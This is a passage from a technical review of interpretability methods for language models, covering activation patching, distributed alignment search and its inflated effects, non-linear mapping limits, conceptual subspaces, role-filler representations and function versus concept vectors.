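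If we set w = (0, 1) instead, the output ignores the first coordinate and the input never changes the second. Patching the whole state now has no effect, while the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore place such pathways at one end of a continuous range. For a task with two possible answers, the largest effect that a single direction can have just before the output is

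largest effect / whole-state effect ≈ ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between Δ and w. The median angle in their experiments was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

#### Changing only the training objective

DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer rises. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it isn't optimized to raise that probability. At the last state before the output, it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, which gives a known reference value, T.

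Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at that last state in 14 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. With a cross-entropy objective, its median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. They had found a direction that could exceed T in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of them. They then retrained DAS from the same initial directions to minimise the squared distance between its effect and T. The resulting effect was typically within about 3% of T. Only the objective had changed, so it must have caused most of the excess.

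Earlier in the network, whole-state patching at one word usually has a smaller effect than T, because the answer also depends on other words. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS with cross-entropy at 18,221 combinations of layer and part of the sentence in six small models, and it had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489. At 4,300, DAS changed the answer significantly although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04T), but a map based on them would still include places where the model does not appear to use the concept.

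Switching to a squared error doesn't fix this. If training aims for T when the whole state at that word contributes much less than T, the learned effect is still too large. If training aims for the whole state's effect instead, the learned effect comes close to it.

#### Comparing each learned effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned effect:

1. Patch the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and keep the larger effect that this place contributes.
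2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that value. Attribute any excess to the direction that the training chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the model.
3. If the whole state has no effect there but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the model uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch while holding all later attention weights at their values in the base run. If the effect disappears, the patch worked by changing how much later words attend to earlier ones.

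The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B as it judges a film from the text "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Patches go in both directions between this review and a matching negative one. All effects are given as multiples of T.

| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
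| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The results for "sweet" are unremarkable. Judging by the learned direction, "cherished" seems to supply most of the sentiment information at layer 10, but the whole state there supplies only a tenth of T. Nearly all of the direction's excess over the whole state came from a change in attention. At the last state the excess is even larger, and attention contributes nothing to it.

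This changes how several published results should be read. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. DAS ranks first mainly because it is the only method whose objective seeks a large effect, whereas CausalGym took such scores to mean that DAS finds the features with the most causal influence. However, CausalGym also inferred a route through the sentence for one grammatical construction, and this route held up when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map for a 1-billion-parameter model.

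A larger effect than whole-state patching doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream has such an effect, yet their other experiments support it. The comparison measures how much of an effect the model itself produces, not whether the direction represents the intended concept. It also works best when the predicted answer is the one the source prompt would give. In experiments that try to change only one property of a city, whole-state patching changes the others too, so it fails by design and gives no useful reference for the size of the effect.

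The check can also miss a real effect if the model produces it only through three or more parts of the sentence together. All the measurements come from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

### When the map does the work

DAS matches activations to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm by rotating them. A rotation is a very restricted kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

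- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite pieces of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a distinct activation, the activation identifies the input, and a flexible enough map can use it to compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After the experimenter changes that variable's value, the map can select an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts, so the map does the algorithm's computation and the network only produces the output.

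These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, because some models might be unable to rank certain words first, but this seems rare in practice.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was again to complete sentences with the name that appears only once, and the hypothesised algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names.

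Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on a model with random weights when the non-linear map was made from an eight-layer network. Such a model cannot do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it. The flexible maps could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. A high score with such a map therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the algorithm.

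Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the matching problem described earlier, in which the answer depends on whether two pairs both match or both differ. With linear maps, accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest where the network combines the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. However, no map did much better than 50% for another algorithm, which stores the first item and computes the answer from there. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the non-linear map was too small for that algorithm.

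#### Whether constraints on the map are enough

One reply is that we learn something about the network when an algorithm fits it under a simple map that extends to new cases, but not when the algorithm fits perfectly under an unlimited map. Geiger and colleagues connect this problem to a long philosophical debate about when a physical system performs a computation. Early theories required only that some mapping link the system's states to the steps of the computation. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, and many philosophers concluded that stricter criteria were needed. Geiger and colleagues argue for tying the choice of criteria to generalisation and prediction.

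The Pythia results give some support to linearity as a constraint. The accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the 410-million-parameter model's own performance, and came close to 100% only at the end. But the case for linearity has to come from outside the experiment. Researchers have found some concepts that models encode non-linearly, and a linear map could miss them. If the experimenter allows more complex maps to find such concepts, it is unclear how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and leave it unresolved.

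Requiring linearity doesn't rule out every false success either. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. All the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured came from linear subspaces, most of them a single direction.

Requiring the map to generalise is a useful additional constraint. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the non-linear map failed on the test set. Its earlier score of 100% was also on unseen sentences, but their names had appeared in training. The test cases therefore have to differ from the training cases in a way that the map cannot handle by memorisation.

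Even then, testing for generalisation may not reveal an inflated effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested two-name sentences with new templates, DAS still exceeded T at the last state before the output in all 13 cases. New examples remove any gain from fitting the direction to particular words, but not a gain from pushing the output in a way that works equally well on all examples. The excess often disappeared when the new examples used a different grammatical construction.

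The map must therefore be restricted, but requiring it to be linear and to generalise is not enough. These restrictions make it less likely that the algorithm comes from the map rather than the model, but they do not show that the model normally uses that algorithm. They also do not rule out other explanations. Other researchers had already shown that several different algorithms can fit the same network, so an experimenter who has tested only one cannot assume that the others would fail.

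### Repeating the analysis on an untrained network

One safeguard is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, keeping the same prompts, layer, subspace size, type of map and amount of training for the map. Because this network has learned nothing, any success must come from the map or from information about the input that random weights happen to preserve.

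If a map reaches 95% accuracy on a trained model and 94% on an untrained one, the first score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. If the untrained network scores close to chance, the map alone cannot explain the trained model's high score. The non-linear maps on the Pythia models fail this test completely, while the linear maps pass it. A linear method can still fail in other settings. CausalGym reported that DAS produced some causal effect even in newly initialised models.

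A low score from a network with random weights does not rule out a dormant pathway in the trained model, because training may have created the pathway that makes the patch misleading. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, an untrained network also provides a baseline for a whole network, and cannot show whether the trained model uses a particular word at a particular layer. Whole-state patching in the trained model tests that more directly, and their full check needs at most five patched runs for each pair of prompts.

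## Whether relations between concepts are used, and not only single concepts

Suppose a model has read "Earth's natural satellite" and is about to answer "moon". An experimenter replaces its internal state with one from a run in which the model read a description of a lamp, and the model answers "lamp". The state evidently carries the concept the model will name. But this result gives no reason to think the model uses the fact that the concept moon is closer to star than to lamp, because a model that gave every object an arbitrary code and looked up the word for each code would also answer "lamp".

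A test of whether a model uses relations between concepts has to change a relation and predict a result that depends on it. One way is to keep the same concepts and change how they are related, as when "the dog chased the cat" becomes "the cat chased the dog". Another is to ask a question whose answer depends on the relation, such as whether corgis share a property that dogs have. A third is to measure the step from moon to lamp in one context and check whether the same step leads from moon to lamp in another context, where the model represents both concepts along different axes.

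### Finding a subspace that many layers share

Xu and colleagues tested the step between concepts as part of their interventions on the reverse-dictionary task. Each prompt gives worked examples, such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", then a new description and an arrow. The researchers drew the examples from a fifth of the 1,854 everyday objects and repeated each experiment with five random sets of examples. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta and the largest of the six they studied, named the right object 74.6% of the time after one example and 88.0% after 24.

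To find out where the model represents the objects, Xu and colleagues worked with the states at the last token, from which the model predicts the word:

1. At each layer, they found the axes that account for 95% of the variation among the states for different objects.
2. They compared these axes between layers. The axes changed quickly up to about layers 36–40 and overlapped heavily from then on, so they kept layers 38 to 79.
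3. They looked for an arrangement of the objects that all these layers have in common, using generalized canonical correlation analysis.
4. They decided how many dimensions to keep by shuffling the objects separately in each layer, 500 times, and counting only the dimensions that agreed across layers better than the shuffled data did.

The third step minimises

Σ ‖G − X_ℓW_ℓ‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. X_ℓ holds the states at layer ℓ, one row per object, and G is the common arrangement, also with one row per object. W_ℓ projects that layer's states onto the common arrangement, so each layer has its own version of the subspace. For Llama 3.1 70B, the result had about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Xu and colleagues call it the conceptual subspace.

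This procedure does not optimize directions to change the model's answer, so it avoids the inflated effects that can arise when DAS trains a subspace to do so.

### Patching, ablating and isolating the subspace

In the patching experiments, Xu and colleagues corrupted one part of the prompt at a time by mismatching the descriptions in the examples, mismatching the words in the examples, or replacing the query description with another. They then used the subspace formula given earlier to copy only the part of the intact run's state that lies in the conceptual subspace into the corrupted run.

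With 24 examples, the patch recovered 90.9% of the lost log-probability when the descriptions were corrupted and 87.8% when the words were corrupted, both at around layer 40. When the query was corrupted, it recovered 98.2% at around layer 42 and still recovered 82.2% at layer 78. Patching random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

Ablating the subspace at a single layer did the most damage at layers 44–45 and 77–78, where the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1, leaving its probability below about 37% of its former value. Performance did not collapse, so the model must have had another way to reach the answer.

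Isolation, the reverse of ablation, keeps only Ph, the part of the state inside the subspace. If the model still performs well, the subspace is sufficient for the later layers to work from. Isolating the subspace left Llama 3.1 70B's performance close to the original at most layers and reduced it only towards the end of the network, where the model probably has to turn a concept into a particular token.

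Xu and colleagues also traced how the model builds the subspace, by patching attention heads one at a time. The heads that mattered when the examples were corrupt were mostly in layers 17–40. Those before about layer 38 attended mainly to the examples, and those after about layer 40 attended mainly to the query and the final arrow. In the early and middle layers, the heads that mattered wrote more strongly into the subspace than other heads. The interventions gave a similar pattern on four other tasks from research on function vectors (vectors that make a model perform a task): giving antonyms, naming a country's capital, locating landmarks, and locating national parks.

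These results concern the information the subspace carries. They could look much the same if the model had an arbitrary code for each object, as long as the codes lay in the subspace.

### Carrying a step from one context into another

The transfer experiment bears more directly on relations. Suppose that with one set of examples the model places moon at (3, 1) and lamp at (1, 2), so the step from moon to lamp is (−2, 1). With another set, the whole arrangement is rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so moon is at (−1, 3) and lamp is at (−2, 1). Adding the original step to moon now gives (−3, 4), which is not lamp's position. If the experimenter rotates the step as well, it becomes (−1, −2), and adding that to moon gives (−2, 1), which is lamp's position.

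Xu and colleagues did the same in the full conceptual subspace. They learned the rotation, Q, from some of the objects and tested it on others. For a source context s and a target context t, the new state is

h′ = h_moon,t + W_t Q W_sᵀ(h_lamp,s − h_moon,s)

The bracketed term is the step from moon to lamp in the source context. W_sᵀ expresses that step in the source's axes, Q rotates it, and W_t writes it into the target's state.

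A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can map the step to the right place only if moon and lamp have much the same relation to the other objects in both contexts. If the model assigned new arbitrary codes in each context, a rotation learned from star and raisin would not work for lamp. Testing on new objects matters because a rotation in 1,180 dimensions can fit many of its training objects even if the two arrangements have little in common.

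The score is the change in log p(lamp) − log p(moon). It peaked at 17.1 around layer 44 and was still 10.4 at layer 78. With more examples, the score approached that of a patch made within a single context, and it was far above the score for random subspaces.

A score of 17.1 multiplies the odds of "lamp" against "moon" by about 27 million, but if the model initially gives "moon" a probability of 90% and "lamp" one in ten million, "lamp" ends up only about three times as probable as "moon". The score also rises if the patch just makes "moon" less probable. Testing a deliberately wrong rotation within the same subspace would show how much of the score comes from this drop in the probability of "moon", but Xu and colleagues compared the transfer only with random subspaces and with the patch within one context.

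The experiment is good evidence that the model arranges objects similarly across contexts, and that later layers respond to an object's position in that arrangement. It is weaker evidence that the model compares objects in order to answer. After the patch, the model only has to name the object at the new position, which it could do without working out how far that object is from any other. The two contexts also share the same task and differ only in their worked examples.

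### How much the random subspaces rule out

Xu and colleagues matched the random subspaces to the conceptual subspace in number of dimensions but not in variance, which *Refit the Probe* did match for single directions. A random subspace with 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions contains about 14% of the variation on average. The conceptual subspace probably contains far more, because the method tends to select directions along which the states vary a lot.

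States for 1,854 objects can differ from their average along at most 1,853 directions, and the conceptual subspace takes up 1,180 of these. When the query is corrupt, patching the subspace may therefore come close to patching everything that distinguishes one object from another. The 98.2% recovery shows that the patch copies nearly all the information needed for the answer, but it is weak evidence that the arrangement of the objects matters. This objection applies less to the transfer result, because high variance alone would not make a rotation work for new objects.

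Xu and colleagues tried other sizes from 64 to 2,048 dimensions. Even at 64, the arrangement of the objects stayed nearly constant across layers, but patching restored less of the answer than at 1,180. At 2,048, patching restored more, but the arrangement was much less consistent across layers and contexts. So some of the information that affects the answer seems to lie outside the structure the contexts share.

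The smaller models are harder to interpret, because the conceptual subspace takes up a larger share of their dimensions.

| Model | Dimensions | Conceptual subspace (median) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 1,245 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

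The conceptual subspace had less of an advantage over random ones in the smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 3B the random subspaces often did as well or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that models come to rely cleanly on such a subspace as they get larger, while smaller models use more diffuse representations. That may be right, but intervening on a random subspace with three-quarters of a model's dimensions copies or deletes most of the state. The comparison would therefore be less informative in smaller models even if they used their concepts in the same way as larger ones.

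#### Firmer reliance or more redundancy

As the number of examples rose, ablating the subspace reduced performance less, while isolating it preserved performance deeper into the network. Together, these results look more like growing redundancy than the "more robust reliance on the subspace" that Xu and colleagues infer. The isolation result fits their reading, but if the model relied more on the subspace, ablation should reduce performance more. With more examples, the subspace is enough by itself at more layers, but the model also has more information elsewhere, or can rebuild what it has lost by attending to the prompt again.

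Part of the change may come from measuring the effect in log-probability. The further the right word is ahead of its rivals, the less its log-probability falls when ablation reduces that lead by a given amount. Suppose the right word leads its only rival by 3 logits and ablation reduces the lead by 2. The word's log-probability falls by about 0.26. If the lead were 6, the same reduction would lower it by only about 0.02. Reporting the lead in logits would help to separate greater confidence from greater redundancy.

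### Category membership and similarity

A question about inheritance requires a model to relate two concepts, because the answer depends on whether one is a kind of the other. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) used made-up properties so that models could not have learned the answers in training. A typical question was "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?"

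The model could answer by checking whether a robin is a bird, or by judging how similar robins and birds are. To distinguish these, Rodriguez and colleagues took objects from the same database as Xu and colleagues and built 4,032 pairs. Half paired a category with one of its members, and the other half paired a category with a similar or dissimilar non-member. On a similarity measure based on people's judgments, "bee" scores 0.92 with "bird" and "penguin" only 0.82, even though only the penguin is a bird.

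Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered 79–85% of these questions correctly. Their preference for "yes" rose with similarity (a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68). Rodriguez and colleagues then used DAS to look for a subspace that represents whether the second noun is a kind of the first. Patching this subspace from the question about robins into one about orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

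The table shows interchange intervention accuracy at the best location in each model. "Conflicting pairs" match a category with either a member that is unlike it or a non-member that resembles it. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with a second measure of similarity, based on how words are used in text.

| Model | Human similarity: all pairs | Human similarity: conflicting pairs | Text similarity: all pairs | Text similarity: conflicting pairs |
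|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The subspace evidently reflects both category membership and similarity, even though DAS was trained on examples in which only membership predicted the answer. When Rodriguez and colleagues instead trained it on pairs where membership and similarity agreed, accuracy dropped in every model on pairs where the two conflicted. They conclude that the models' representations entangle the two relations. Some of the drop may come from the models' own mistakes, since they also make errors based on similarity without any intervention.

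As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained DAS to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". DAS did worse on this task, so it was not simply learning an arbitrary pairing of states and words. But the premise always gives the first noun the property in question, so the answer is "yes" exactly when the second noun is a kind of the first. A subspace that carried only the coming "yes" or "no" would therefore pass the test too. This is less likely, though not ruled out, because the best results came from the middle layers at the end of the second noun, before the model had read the rest of the question. Patching membership into a question where the properties do not match would be a better test, because the answer should then stay "no".

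### Where broader and narrower concepts take effect

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, also studied categories, but asked where in the network a model stores them. They used 892 prompts about animals, food and trees, covering 241 concepts in 30 small hierarchies, such as one that places soda and tea under beverages. Grok-3, an AI model, arranged the hierarchies from nouns in WordNet, a dictionary database.

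In one example, Almeida and colleagues took the state at "turmeric" from the prompt "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric". They copied it into the position of "cherry" in "The color of a cherry is" and measured how much the logit for "yellow" rose. They repeated this at every layer and averaged the depths of the five layers with the largest effects, weighting larger effects more heavily. They then compared this average for each narrower concept with the average for the broader concept above it.

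Across six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the narrower concept usually came first, in around 61–78% of cases. There were large exceptions, such as trees, where the figure was 89% in Gemma 2 9B but 22% in Llama 2 7B. Of the 18 combinations of model and category, 16 showed a significant tendency on one statistical test and 14 on another. Patching single attention heads gave much less consistent results. Word frequency may also play a part, since it was associated with the ordering in six of the 12 combinations where it could be tested.

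This shows that concepts at different levels tend to have their effects at different depths, but it doesn't show that the model uses the relation between them. The patch replaces everything at the noun, and the question is about colour. A model could answer it from separate facts about turmeric and cherries, without linking turmeric to spices. A test of whether the link matters would need a question that depends on it, like the ones about inheritance.

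### Changing a word's role while keeping the word

Sentences relate concepts in another way. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that only added up the vectors for the words would represent them identically. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models combine each word, which they call a filler, with a role such as subject or object. They approximated a model's states with the formula

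h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If "dogs" is (1, 2) and the subject role is (3, 1), their product contains 3, 1, 6 and 2. W and b then convert the sum of these products into a vector the same size as the model's state.

The main tests used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's states at each layer, then replaced the states for all text that varied between prompts with the formula's output. On each task, accuracy fell by an average of at most 2.4 percentage points, so the formula kept nearly everything GPT-OSS needed for these tasks.

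The formula also let the researchers change only a word's role. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. They made the change at every layer and at every token whose state should contain information about the word. GPT-OSS then had to rewrite the sentence in the present tense with "polite" in its new place.

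| Edit | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

The average over all 31 types of edit was 90.3%, with 100 trials of each. GPT-OSS had to work out the new answer itself, because the edits did not contain it. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, but the vector for that edit does not depend on the other two numbers. Moving a relative clause can also require a different verb form. If "who helped the poet" moves from "the doctor" to "the lawyers", the present-tense verb changes from "helps" to "help", so the model has to take account of the new relation when it writes the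 verb.

Information about a word's role seems to be spread across more tokens than information about the word itself. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the states at the word, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but changing its role worked much less often. An experimenter who patched only one token could therefore find the word but miss its relation to the rest of the sentence.

#### Sentence structure or word order

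Moving "polite" changes its place in the word order as well as its grammatical role, so the model might be using only the order. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth. In the first sentence it then describes the object of the verb, but in the second it is inside the phrase beginning with "behind". If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence should work on the other.

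The edits succeeded in 94–100% of trials on the sentences they were designed for. With prepositional phrases like these, edits designed for one sentence worked on the other at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, these mismatched edits worked more often in some conditions, reaching 61% in one. GPT-OSS is therefore sensitive to sentence structure, but the edits for relative clauses may rely partly on word order.

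#### Combinations that the formula had not seen

The formula might still have learned a separate vector for each combination, so that "scientist as subject" had nothing in common with "scientist as object". To check, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some of the combinations. If a prompt contains n of the omitted combinations and the model does not combine words and roles systematically, it can do no better than put the n words into the n empty places at random, which succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one in six for three words.

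When prompts contained several of the missing combinations, the formula did much better than this on all six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic. For the other five tasks, the result is good evidence that the model builds its representation of a word in a role from parts it reuses.

McCoy and colleagues had to specify the roles in advance for each task. A successful fit shows that their roles contain at least the information the model needs, but the roles may draw distinctions that the model does not make. Because each edit changes every layer, the experiments do not show where the model first computes a word's role. They also changed only relations that the prompt had just set up, such as which noun "polite" describes. Testing whether a model uses the relations it has learned between concepts, such as moon's closeness to star, requires a separate experiment.

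## Whether the most abstract representations are the ones that drive answers

A prompt can ask for the opposite of "hot" in English or French, as an open or multiple-choice question. The relation, antonymy, is the same in every case. A representation of that relation is abstract to the extent that it also stays the same when the wording, language or question format changes. It may be abstract in only one respect, for example staying the same across languages but not across question formats.

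An abstract representation may have no effect on a model's answers. For example, a model could have one representation of "antonym" that is identical in every format but doesn't affect the answer, and another that appears only in multiple-choice questions and determines which option the model picks.

### Two rankings of the same attention heads

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether the attention heads that represent a relation most abstractly are also the ones that produce the answer. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in open questions in English, open questions involving French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all. Each prompt gave three or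 five worked examples of a relation, followed by a new word. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B.

They ranked every attention head in two ways:

- **Causal effect:** They corrupted the examples, so that "hot → cold, big → small" became "house → cold, eagle → small". They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
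- **Invariance:** They applied representational similarity analysis to each head's outputs. The reference table had a 1 wherever two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format, and a 0 elsewhere.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effects. Earlier researchers introduced function vectors and showed that adding one to the residual stream can make a model perform a task without examples. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that rank highest on invariance.

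The top 100 heads in the two rankings were mostly different. For each model, the last column below gives the overlap we would expect if both lists were drawn at random from that model's heads.

| Model | Heads shared by the top 20s | Heads shared by the top 100s | Expected by chance (top 100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
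| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The heads with the largest causal effects are therefore seldom the most abstract ones. But the longer lists overlap at least about three times as much as expected by chance, so the two properties are somewhat related.

### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts to compare the effects of the two vectors. One prompt gave three examples of antonyms, then two of translation from English to French, and then the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector, multiplied by ten, to the residual stream at the last token. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

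| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector had a slightly larger effect when its format matched the prompt's. The function vector from French questions promoted "su" and "dou", which begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet", so it carried the right relation but also the wrong language. The one from multiple-choice questions mostly promoted the bracket that opens an answer such as "(d)", whereas the concept vector promoted "sweet" every time.

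Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the multiplier and the number of heads, so this example may be unusually favourable. Across all the relations, though, concept vectors had more consistent effects than function vectors when the source format changed. When the ambiguous prompt was in Spanish, an antonym vector from English questions made the model produce Spanish antonyms, so concept vectors don't simply promote English words.

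However, concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. They seem to strengthen a relation the prompt has already introduced, whereas function vectors can introduce one. Steering, like patching, may also work through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

Some relations may have no abstract representation of this kind. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found no linear representation of "previous" or "next" that stayed the same across formats. They also report that a model can form the correct concept vector and still give the wrong answer, as we would expect if something else determined the output.

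### How much function vectors depend on format

For the same relation, function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. Those from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym".

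The geometry doesn't quite establish this. Suppose each function vector has a part of length 1 for the relation and a perpendicular part of length 3 for the format, giving a squared length of 10. Two different relations in the same format would then have a cosine similarity of 9/10. The same relation in two formats would have a similarity of only 1/10, even though the relation part was identical in both.

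Patching across formats gives this possibility some support. When Opiełka and colleagues copied a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open questions in English, the most effective head in Llama 3.1 70B raised the probability of the right answer by 23 points. When the output came from French questions, the most effective head raised it by 41 points. A head's output can therefore help restore a relation in another format. Copying into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability by at most 2 points, so the experiment provides little evidence about what drives multiple-choice answers. For each of the six pairs of formats, none of the five most effective heads was among the top five concept-vector heads.

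*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives another reason not to infer too much from the angle between vectors. Nadaf took vectors from the whole residual stream, rather than from selected heads, and tested them on 12 tasks, each with eight differently worded templates. In Llama 3.1 8B, an antonym vector produced the right answer 73.8% of the time with its own template and 74.4% with the others. Across six models, adding the cosine similarity between two vectors to the task as a predictor explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer. But the templates were all open-ended, so these results don't contradict the finding about multiple-choice questions.

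Changing how a prompt specifies the task also changes which attention heads matter. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks through either written instructions or worked examples. The two methods shared only four of their top 20 heads, ranked by causal effect, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models and seven in the 3-billion-parameter ones. By contrast, *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) found that function vectors for translating from English into different languages shared most of their top heads. Function vectors therefore seem partly abstract, and how abstract they appear depends on what the experimenter changes.

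### Changing the word but not the language

Experiments on translation give a more favourable picture of abstract representations. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five examples of word translation and a new word to translate. One prompt might translate "book" from German into Italian, and another "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the whole state at the last token from the "book" run into the "lemon" run, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs:

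| Layer patched | Favoured answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the patch changed the output language without changing the word. To change the word but not the language, Dumas and colleagues copied the states at the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model favoured the Chinese word for "book".

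This result alone doesn't show that the model represents "book" in the same way in every language. It might have a separate procedure for each pair of languages, including one for translating German words into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the states from five prompts that translated "book" between different pairs of languages. If each state is the sum of a part c for the concept and a part lᵢ for the language, averaging leaves the concept intact:

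mean of (c + lᵢ) = c + mean of lᵢ

Patching in the average across languages made the correct Chinese word more probable than patching from a single language pair did. If the concept and the language were inseparable, the average should have been a mixture that the model would struggle to translate. Averaging over five sets of examples in the same language pair gave no such improvement, so the gain didn't come from averaging itself. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B, also did better with the average across languages.

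The main test was flawed because one of the five averaged prompts gave the word in Chinese, the language of the answer. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *When Meanings Meet* by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They tested 256 pairs of nouns on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the intended word at least as accurately as in normal translation.

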